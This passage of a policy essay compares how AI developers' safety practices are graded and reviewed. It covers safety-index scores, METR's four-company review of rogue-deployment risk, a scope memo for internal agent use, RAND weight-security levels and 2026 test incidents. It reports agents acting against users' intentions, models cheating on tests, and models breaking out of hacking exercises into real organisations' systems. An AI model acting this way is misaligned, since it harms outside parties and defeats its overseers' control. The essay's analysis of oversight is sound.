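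All these graders face the problem that a company may not do what it has written. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Google promised at an international summit to report on its safety testing, but Fortune (2025) reported that it took three weeks to publish a six-page model card after making Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in 2025. British lawmakers called this a breach of trust, while Google DeepMind defended its conduct. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it.

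Outsiders could catch the company in these cases because the broken promise was visible, but they would not be able to see a breach of most of the important promises. For example, no outsider can check whether a developer has kept a promise to separate its model weights from the rest of its network. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their weights and has to assume their official reports are true.

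A company can therefore raise its score by writing more. Amazon earned the highest security score in SaferAI's study, 74%, with nearly three pages of detail that included the names of its encryption standards. Amazon's security may well be excellent, but a developer with equally good security that chose not to describe it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, would have scored close to zero. In the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly because it had published its whistleblowing policy and answered the survey thoroughly. Publishing the policy has some value, since employees can hold OpenAI to it, but it does not show that OpenAI treats whistleblowers any better than before.

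A company's score can also fall because it publishes less detail. Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that reviewed its decisions. In a later version of its framework, it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered its score. SaferAI's readers cannot tell whether Google DeepMind disbanded the councils or only stopped naming them.

Google DeepMind has made a version of this point. After the July 2025 ratings, a spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts" and that the company's approach went well beyond what they had captured. This is a fair criticism of SaferAI's method, which ignores everything outside the framework. It is a weaker criticism of the institute, which looked at research and invited companies to supply information that was not public. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder,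 replied that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments, which implies that the omission was deliberate. If the company's best work is not public, its complaint is an argument for giving a reviewer internal access, as four companies have done with METR.

Outsiders can avoid the problem of empty promises by testing the models themselves, because the results don't depend on how much a company publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in tests by the safety company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, against 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so the tests don't yield a single ranking of companies. They also don't show who at Google would have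 had the authority to delay a release.

### Have the scores moved?

The institute has graded the five leading American developers four times. The first edition's grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
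|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | D | F |

Most of the improvement came between the first two editions, and the grades have barely changed since then, apart from xAI's fall. SaferAI's ratings of the weakest companies also rose early on. According to TIME, xAI's score went from 0% in October 2024 to 18% in July 2025 and Meta's from 14% to 22%, while the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind fell.

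Part of this movement came from changes in the method. SaferAI made its criteria more detailed between the two rounds. It also stopped counting research papers and model cards, which probably lowered Google DeepMind's score. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much companies disclose about their models, shows how large such effects might be. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average rose from 37 points out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new indicators and included companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so the averages alone don't show how much less open the existing companies had become.

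Where companies did change, other causes usually explain it better than the scoring does. In May 2024, five months before SaferAI's first ratings, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. xAI had a draft by February 2025, and a company with a framework will always score higher than it did without one. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. Anthropic claims that its own policy of September 2023 encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the order of events is consistent with the claim. If it is right, good practice spread because competitors copied each other. Scoring may still have helped, because the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was already grading companies'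 safety policies while OpenAI was still working on its own.

Companies have also weakened their commitments despite low scores. Days before it released its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic removed a promise to have protection against insider threats in place by then. In August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main justification is that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges by July, and Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+.

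The most promising sign that scoring works is a small change in what companies publish. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its whistleblowing policy, which the institute highlighted. A year later, Anthropic had published one too. Anthropic may have been responding to the index, but American states were also passing AI safety laws during those months. By contrast, xAI had answered the institute's earlier surveys but did not reply in 2026.

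## Comparing how developers use AI inside the company

Published documents contain very little about how a developer's own staff use AI. METR collected much more information from four companies at once, a few weeks before the Future of Life Institute sent out its 2026 questionnaire. METR's project is the closest thing yet to a horizontal review of AI developers and the best available test of whether a reviewer can gather comparable non-public evidence.

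### METR's review of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part. METR assessed all four over the same period, from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report is over 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that helped METR negotiate the project's agreements.

METR examined whether the AI agents that the companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Each also shared unpublished information on what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its models were improving.

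METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covered the harmful actions that agents were able to take, motive covered whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covered whether they could succeed despite the companies' safeguards. To assess means, METR used six benchmarks (standard tests that give every model the same tasks) and eight open-ended challenges, such as working out how to imitate sunlight. To assess motive, it looked at cases of actual misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The incidents came from published reports, METR's own tests and private disclosures by the companies.

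METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not one able to withstand a serious effort by the company to shut it down.

METR reviewed each company over a period, whereas most outside assessments look at one model when it is released. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) argues that periodic reviews are much more promising for risks from misalignment. This is a good argument, because an assessment at release comes too late to affect internal deployment. Periodic reviews also make comparison easier, because companies release models at different times and reviews tied to releases would not cover the same weeks.

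Much of this resembles bank supervision, including the private report that METR wrote for each company before writing anything for the public. The closest equivalent at the Federal Reserve is the topical study, because METR could not require any company to correct a weakness. Still, four rivals gave sensitive material to the same outside organization in the same month, though no law required it, which supports the first premise.

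### The price of cooperation

METR describes the project as a pilot not designed to provide robust accountability, and gives an unusually full account of the concessions it made.

Unlike a bank under examination, a company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports first, so a company that disliked what it read could have withdrawn, and the public would have received a report on the remaining three without learning that a fourth had dropped out.

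The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves or have METR anonymize it. METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgment was subjective and that some interesting details were removed without a note. Anonymity especially weakens a comparison, because a reader who learns that one of four companies had a certain problem can tell that practices vary but not which company should improve.

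METR needs good relations with the companies it assesses more than they need its evaluations, as a reader commented below METR's summary. It takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models and cannot do this sort of work unless they give it access. It therefore objected to redactions only when it thought it had a fairly strong case, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment.

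METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which was its most damaging concession for a horizontal review. If readers learn only that agents were doing significant engineering work at AI companies, for instance, they cannot know whether one company depended on them far more than another. The Federal Reserve did not publicly rank banks in its 2011 pay review either, but it told each bank where it fell short and required it to write a plan. METR could criticize a company in a private report, but the company could ignore the criticism.

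The evidence was also uneven. Separately from the review, a member of Anthropic's staff had arranged for METR to test the company's safeguards from the inside, and METR used the results in the review. METR had no similar test results for Google, Meta or OpenAI. If METR had ranked the four companies, Anthropic might have looked worse only because it had let someone search harder for its weaknesses.

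METR's main defence is that no company could veto the public report. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluations to companies for approval. This time it gave them a week's notice by sending a draft before publication, and made only minor changes in response to their comments. It also says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report states otherwise. METR stands by those conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

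This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt. A company that expected to come last might well have refused to join a ranking, and METR had no way to pressure it. Even if no company is named, a government can learn from an industry-wide conclusion that a risk exists at the leading companies. Legislators want to know this, and Painter (2026), the president of METR, addressed industry-wide patterns on its behalf in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. But leaving out names means that the case for horizontal reviews has been only partly tested. METR showed that an outsider can collect similar evidence from several developers, but not, in public, that the evidence was similar enough to say who was doing better.

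### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their own safety tests on each other's released models. The tests produced public comparisons of the models, but not of how the companies use AI internally. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies turned off some of the safeguards that normally surround their models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

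In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI warned against treating the results as an exact like-for-like comparison, because each company knew its own models far better than its rival's.

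None of this shows how either company worked. Anthropic could learn how o3 responded to a dangerous request, but not who at OpenAI had approved o3 for staff use or whether anyone kept records of what it did there. Models are also much easier to compare than working practices. The tester writes the questions, puts them to every model and marks all the answers by the same standard. A reviewer of working practices has to rely on records that each company designed for its own purposes.

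### After the pilot

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By late November it had apparently not yet published a second report covering several companies. Since May, its work inside developers has examined one company at a time.

On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of a report Anthropic had written about itself. Two days later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a summary of a pilot inside OpenAI. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The largest of these projects is METR's *Independent Assessment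 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research and development.

| Review | Companies | What the evaluators saw | Company control over the public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Best internal models and unpublished information on their use | Could redact but not veto; METR noted only redactions it judged highly relevant |
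| OpenAI pilot, July to August | OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic | The company's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; it made no redactions |
| Study of research speed, August to October | Anthropic | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models; staff interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

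METR's position at Anthropic has since strengthened. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. The day before this announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR promises in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* that its own report will describe the limits on its access.

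A company can give reviewers more access without letting the public see more. In the study of research speed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A reviewer who wanted to publish a comparison of several companies would probably hear the same objection from all of them.

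Anthropic compared the new arrangement to regulators permanently stationing inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is fair, but the Federal Reserve still needed separate programmes to look across the banks. With evaluators inside several developers, METR could in principle review them all using a common scope. It would first have to settle the terms, including what it could disclose about redactions. In the studies it published this autumn, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something but could not do the same for OpenAI. Under those terms, a joint report would show readers that evidence on Anthropic was missing, while the section on OpenAI would look complete.

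METR has also continued to test public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed how useful these models are for AI research and warned that their capabilities are getting harder to measure. Such tests do not require a company's permission, but they cannot show how staff use unreleased models.

### A scope memo for internal deployment

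The scope memo below is invented but modelled on those that bank examiners write. It would suit a first horizontal review of internal deployment. Two of its measures come from the fictional scenario by Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which developers report every quarter how much computing power goes to autonomous work and how much automated output a person reviews.

- Objective: establish how each company controls the AI agents its own staff use, and describe the range of practice.
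- Companies: four, all reviewed by the same team.
- Period: 1 to 31 March at every company.
- Sample: 50 agent sessions and 50 changes to code from each company, which the examiners choose at random from the full records.

| Question | Evidence | What to define first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who approves the first internal use of a new model, and has that person ever refused? | Dated approvals for the last three models | Whether internal use begins when one researcher tries an unfinished model or when staff in general can use it |
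| 2. What does the company log when an agent works, and how long does it keep the logs? | Full logs of the 50 sessions | Whether a log must include the agent's reasoning or only its actions |
| 3. What share of agents' work does a person review before it takes effect? | Review records for all changes that month, checked against the 50 sampled | The unit of work, and what counts as a review |
| 4. Who reads the alerts from monitoring, and how soon? | The time of each alert and of each response | Whether a response means opening the alert or deciding what to do about it |
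| 5. How often did agents exceed what their users had allowed? | The company's list of incidents, checked against the 50 sessions | What counts as an incident, and whether failed attempts do |
| 6. What share of computing power goes to work that agents do on their own? | Usage records and the examiners' own estimate | How long an agent must work without a person before its work is autonomous |
| 7. Who can stop all the agents, and when did the company last test this? | The record of the last test, including how long it took | Whether stopping means refusing new tasks or also ending those under way |

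All four companies have to describe the same month because internal use of AI changes quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic staff claimed twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had claimed from another model a few months earlier. If examiners visited one company in April and another in October, they could easily mistake six months of progress for a difference between the companies.

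In the fictional scenario, the resident examiners check the company's answer to the sixth question by making their own estimate of how much work is automated. A wide gap between the two figures shows that something is wrong, which might be dishonesty but could also be a disagreement about what "autonomous" means.

The question on incidents is the hardest to answer fairly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically. Until they all do, a company that looks carefully for incidents will list more of them than a careless one and seem more dangerous. The examiners' sample helps only a little, because if one session in 500 contains an incident, a random sample of 50 has about a one in ten chance of including any. The examiners would do better to add the longest sessions and those in which agents had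 the widest permissions, since incidents are probably more common there.

### Agreeing what the words mean

Suppose that agents at each of two companies make 900 small code changes of 10 lines each and 100 large changes of 500 lines each in a month. Staff at Company A read all of the small changes and none of the large ones, while staff at Company B do the reverse. Company A has therefore reviewed 90% of the changes but only 15% of the lines, and Company B has reviewed 10% of the changes but 85% of the lines. If Company A counts changes and Company B counts lines, they will report 90% and 85%. A reviewer would conclude that the companies have nearly the same practice, even though no type of change is read at both.

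The word "review" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that an engineer studied a change for an hour or only glanced at it before approving it, and some companies might count a check by a second AI model. The examiners could count a change as reviewed only if a named person opened all of it before it took effect. That rule would still include cursory reviews, but it would do so consistently across companies.

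Published figures on how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic vary widely. In informal polls, staff put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make the whole company equally fast. If one developer supplied a poll and another supplied an estimate like METR's, the first developer's speedup could look six times as large even if the two companies were identical.

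Giving every company the same survey would not be enough. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and concluded that the results were little evidence of the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size, the framing and how finely the answer options were divided. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Records of what agents did, where they exist, are better evidence than staff opinions.

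Thresholds are even harder to compare, because each developer sets its own. It can be difficult to tell whether a model has crossed even one company's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If four developers all told a reviewer that their models had not crossed their thresholds, their situations could still be quite different. It would be more useful to ask what the models do without supervision than to ask about thresholds.

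In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, including on what companies are doing now. Her argument supports a review that describes the range of practice before grading developers, since examiners often learn what they should have asked only after seeing how several companies answer.

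Reviewers could avoid many of these problems by asking for records and calculating the percentages themselves. They could use a list of every change, its length and who opened it to calculate the share reviewed, both by number of changes and by number of lines, for every company. If a company will not release the records, its staff could do the calculation while an examiner watches. Reviewers would learn which definitions fail if they tried the questions at two companies before sending them to everyone.

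Some differences in safety practices should remain because companies use AI differently. If one company's agents only suggest code and another's run experiments overnight, the second company needs fuller logs and faster responses to alerts. Equal figures for logging and response times would then point to a weakness at the second company. Reviewers would need something like the bank examiners' vetting meetings to discuss such cases before they judged that a company was behind its peers.

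The companies should be able to comment on the definitions, because they know what their records contain. But they also have an interest in the outcome. Company A would want to count changes and Company B would want to count lines, and each could defend its choice on technical grounds. The reviewers should therefore settle the definitions before they see any company's figures.

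## Comparing security and evaluation practice

Reviewers of internal deployment would have to write their own definitions, but researchers have already written some for the protection of model weights. Tests of dangerous capabilities have no agreed definitions, and in 2026 tests run for four developers went wrong in a way that is directly relevant to the case for side-by-side reviews.

### A common scale for security

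The American research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Who the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker who makes a modest effort and moves on if it fails |
| 3 | A cybercrime syndicate or a disgruntled employee |
| 4 | A capable state's intelligence agency in a routine operation |
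| 5 | The most capable states, when stealing the weights is a top priority |

Without a shared scale, each company's security team decides for itself which attackers to defend against. If one team prepares for criminals and another for foreign spies, both can truthfully report that they have met their goals.

RAND's researchers listed 38 methods of stealing weights, from attacking outdated software to bribing staff. They consulted 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Developers need a defence against a method starting at the lowest level whose class of attacker could realistically use it. Eight methods are probably realistic only for the two strongest classes, so developers need defences against them only at levels 4 and 5. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so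 the top two levels are the least certain.

The scale covers only the theft of weights. A developer could guard its weights well and still lose its best research ideas if an engineer describes them to a friend. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate set of five levels for techniques and know-how. A reviewer would have to state which set of levels a company's "level 3" refers to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to turn the highest level for weights into a detailed standard.

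### What a claimed level is worth

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale in its plans. The February 2025 edition of its safety framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons, and level 4 for models that could automate the work of its own research teams. Readers can't infer the company's current level from these recommendations, because they describe the security that a future model would need.

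In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3, the third of its own numbered standards, into effect. Days earlier, it had narrowed its promise on insider threats. RAND's third level includes insiders, so it is not equivalent to ASL-3.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few doing some level 4 work. The speaker added that nobody states this publicly. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but if it is roughly right, the typical developer could not keep out a determined intelligence agency, and a reviewer would want to know which companies were the exceptions.

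A reviewer could not rank companies by security level even if all of them declared one. A level describes whether an attacker would fail, which depends on the weakest point in the whole company. Two developers might have identical security policies that forbid weights from leaving a locked network, but if one of them has a forgotten copy on an old research server, its real level is much lower. RAND's list of attack methods includes both incorrect settings and poorly guarded copies. A company also cannot prove its level by pointing to the absence of known thefts, because according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years.

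Written requests, such as those the European Commission made about security practice in 2026, can establish which security measures a developer has installed. Reviewers would have to test those measures to learn whether they work. They could hire one team of professional hackers and give it the same conditions at every developer, perhaps four weeks and a junior employee's laptop. The team would record how close it got to the model weights and how soon the company's staff noticed. The results would be comparable across developers, but keeping them in one place would be dangerous.

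Such a team could imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but not a state that spends billions of dollars a year on hacking. A good result would therefore support a claim to level 3 but provide little evidence about level 5. For the upper levels, reviewers would have to inspect how the company had designed its defences and rely more on their own judgement.

### How developers' tests differ

Two developers could run the same hacking test on equally capable models and still report different results, because each decides how to run it.

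The testing method can change which of two models scores higher. *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first models of that name, compares Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. Google also had each model reason through every question 32 times and used the most common answer if there was a clear one. Gemini Ultra then scored 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3%. The change in method added more than six points to Gemini Ultra's score and less than one to GPT-4's. This exam measures general knowledge, but the method can affect scores on a hacking test in the same way, and a few points could decide whether a model appears to have crossed a safety threshold.

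| What differs | Possible settings | How it can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to draw out a model's abilities | One attempt or many; with or without software tools | A half-hearted test makes the model look safer |
| Version tested | An early version or the one released; safety filters on or off | An early version may be weaker, and filters can hide what the model is able to do |
| Time for outside testers | A few days or several weeks | Testers in a hurry drop the hardest questions |
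| Right to publish | Freely, after the company's review, or only through the company | Readers may never see an unfavourable finding |

In the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI answered that outside testers of its o3 model had seen both early versions and the final candidates for release. The longest continuous access any tester received was more than two weeks. OpenAI limited how many queries testers could send, required approval before they published anything about the period before release, and kept the final say over what appeared in its own report. Zhipu AI reported more than three weeks of continuous access and no limit on queries. It selected four publication arrangements, including publication without the company's approval and publication after its review. Zhipu's answers look more generous than OpenAI's, but some may describe plans, because Zhipu had also written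 that it *intended* to share its model with testers.

The survey asked for the longest access that any tester received, so even an honest answer can mislead because it leaves out the shortest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several testing organisations have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. Its disclosure helps readers judge how far to rely on the results, but NPR found that no common rules oblige testers or developers to publish such details.

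*Frontier AI Auditing* observes that the terms of outside testing are usually set in individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. A horizontal review could collect those contracts and compare how many days testers were allowed, which model versions they were given and what rights they had to publish. This would be one of the easiest comparisons, since the terms are already written down and need little interpretation.

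Reviewers could also measure the effort developers put into evaluation by asking each one to run a common set of tasks twice on the same model, first with its usual method and then with settings the reviewers chose for all developers. If a developer's score rose from 40% to 60% under the common settings, its usual method was probably understating what its models could do. Another developer's score might hardly change. Reviewers would need results from several developers to tell whether a 20-point gap was unusual.

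### Four developers and one testing partner

Developers often hire specialists to test whether a model can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the tester hides a piece of information on a practice network and instructs the model to break in and find it. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during such exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation or had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. In most cases, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

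| Company | When its models broke in | How it found out | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, and three more incidents from April onwards | Its own search on 23–24 July; the January incident in August | 30 July; 9 September for the January incident |
| OpenAI | No date given | Irregular told it on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | Irregular says it told all the developers concerned in late July | 5 August |
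| Google | May | Irregular told it in late July | 18 September |

Irregular is an Israeli company that runs security tests for AI developers. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Google's cases also happened in Irregular's tests, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular in all three incidents. Anthropic's later post, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), attributes all four incidents to a single partner, which SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* identifies as Irregular. OpenAI (2026) also named Irregular.

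Ignorance of security is an unlikely explanation for the open connection. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report that defines the five levels. Even experts can leave a connection open, which is one more reason to test a company's defences instead of accepting its description of them.

Published accounts disagree about the number and dates of the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published on 14 August, traced all the disclosures to the same underlying issue in a single test scenario. Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing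 as a single incident". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places all the incidents in May, which contradicts Anthropic's account of events in January and April.

### What a cross-firm review could have seen

If examiners had visited all four developers in February 2026, they could have asked who ran their hacking tests, who had checked that the practice networks were closed, and when. All four developers might have named Irregular. Any of them could have found the open connection by checking its own tests, as Anthropic eventually did, but it could not have known from those tests alone that the same fault threatened its rivals. By comparing the answers, the examiners could have gone to Irregular and dealt with the problem for everyone at once.

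The examiners would have gained by combining the companies' answers and seeing that several developers depended on one firm. A ranking would not have helped, because if all four companies trusted the same supplier to keep the network closed, none of them lagged behind the others. The second premise, that comparison shows weaknesses which single examinations miss, is somewhat stronger than it first appeared, because comparison can also reveal a shared weakness if reviewers ask about suppliers.

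Reading samples of test records would probably have missed the break-ins. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If examiners had read 500 random records from each developer, 2,000 in all, they would have had less than a one in five chance of finding even one. Checking the network directly would have been quicker and more reliable.

A review might well have missed the problem. Irregular worked for all four developers and did not notice it, so a view across several firms helps only if somebody looks for the right thing. Planners with room for two or three reviews a year might also well have chosen weight security instead, because before July a practice network of invented companies seemed a low risk, as Anthropic later acknowledged.

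Irregular's tests also account for only some of the year's incidents. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment and that a separate incident with the Kimi model involved another testing firm. Examiners who focused on the shared supplier would have missed both, so they would have done better to review how every developer and tester contains its tests.

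Reviewers can already compare how quickly two organisations detected problems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, started a hacking test on 25 July in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. At Irregular, more than six months passed between Anthropic's January incident and the discovery of the fault. AISI had an advantage because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a few days earlier and everyone was on alert. But the difference is large enough that a reviewer would want to know what AISI monitored and whether Irregular monitored the same things.

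AISI's test also showed an interaction between two developers' models that neither company could have fully seen from its own records. Of the 19 events the institute identified, two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved a model from another developer. In one of OpenAI's two, according to the company, its model used a login credential that the other developer's agent had left in public view.

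AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

### Incident reports as an alternative

A yearly review might have come too late. The fault went unnoticed from January to late July, so a review at a random time of year would have had only about an even chance of falling in that period. On the Federal Reserve's timetable, examiners who began planning in early January would have started fieldwork around the end of March and might have sent their letters in June, after Google's models had broken into three companies. They could have reported the fault sooner, at the end of fieldwork, but only if they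 had chosen to examine this subject.

News of an incident travelled much faster. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own test records. It had found three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved too. Within eight days, OpenAI's disclosure had led, through a competitor and a supplier, to the discovery of a separate problem in OpenAI's own tests. No review on a fixed calendar could match that speed. This is a strong case for requiring developers to report incidents quickly to each other or to a public body, and for sudden failures it is stronger than the case for a horizontal review.

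Reports, however, depend on somebody noticing a problem. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Google's models broke in during May, and Google learned of it from Irregular more than two months later. A reporting system would have received nothing about any of these cases from January until July, because nobody knew there was anything to report. Examiners can look for faults that nobody has noticed yet.

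Companies also have to be willing to report incidents. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told The Wall Street Journal it had not thought its incidents warranted public disclosure because they caused the affected companies no harm. In early August, The Record asked Irregular whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, and Irregular declined to say. The public learned about Google about six weeks later. If Google had been required to report the incidents to a government office, the government would have known about them even if the details had stayed confidential.

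The American government has so far asked for incident reports without requiring them. On 16 October, three agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of powerful models. According to the Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should share information on "control incidents" and near-misses, in addition to whatever the law already requires. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. Irregular's tests show why this definition may be hard to apply. If a tester tells a model to attack an invented company and it attacks a real one of the same name, one developer could report an uninstructed action while another could decide that the model had only followed a badly written instruction.

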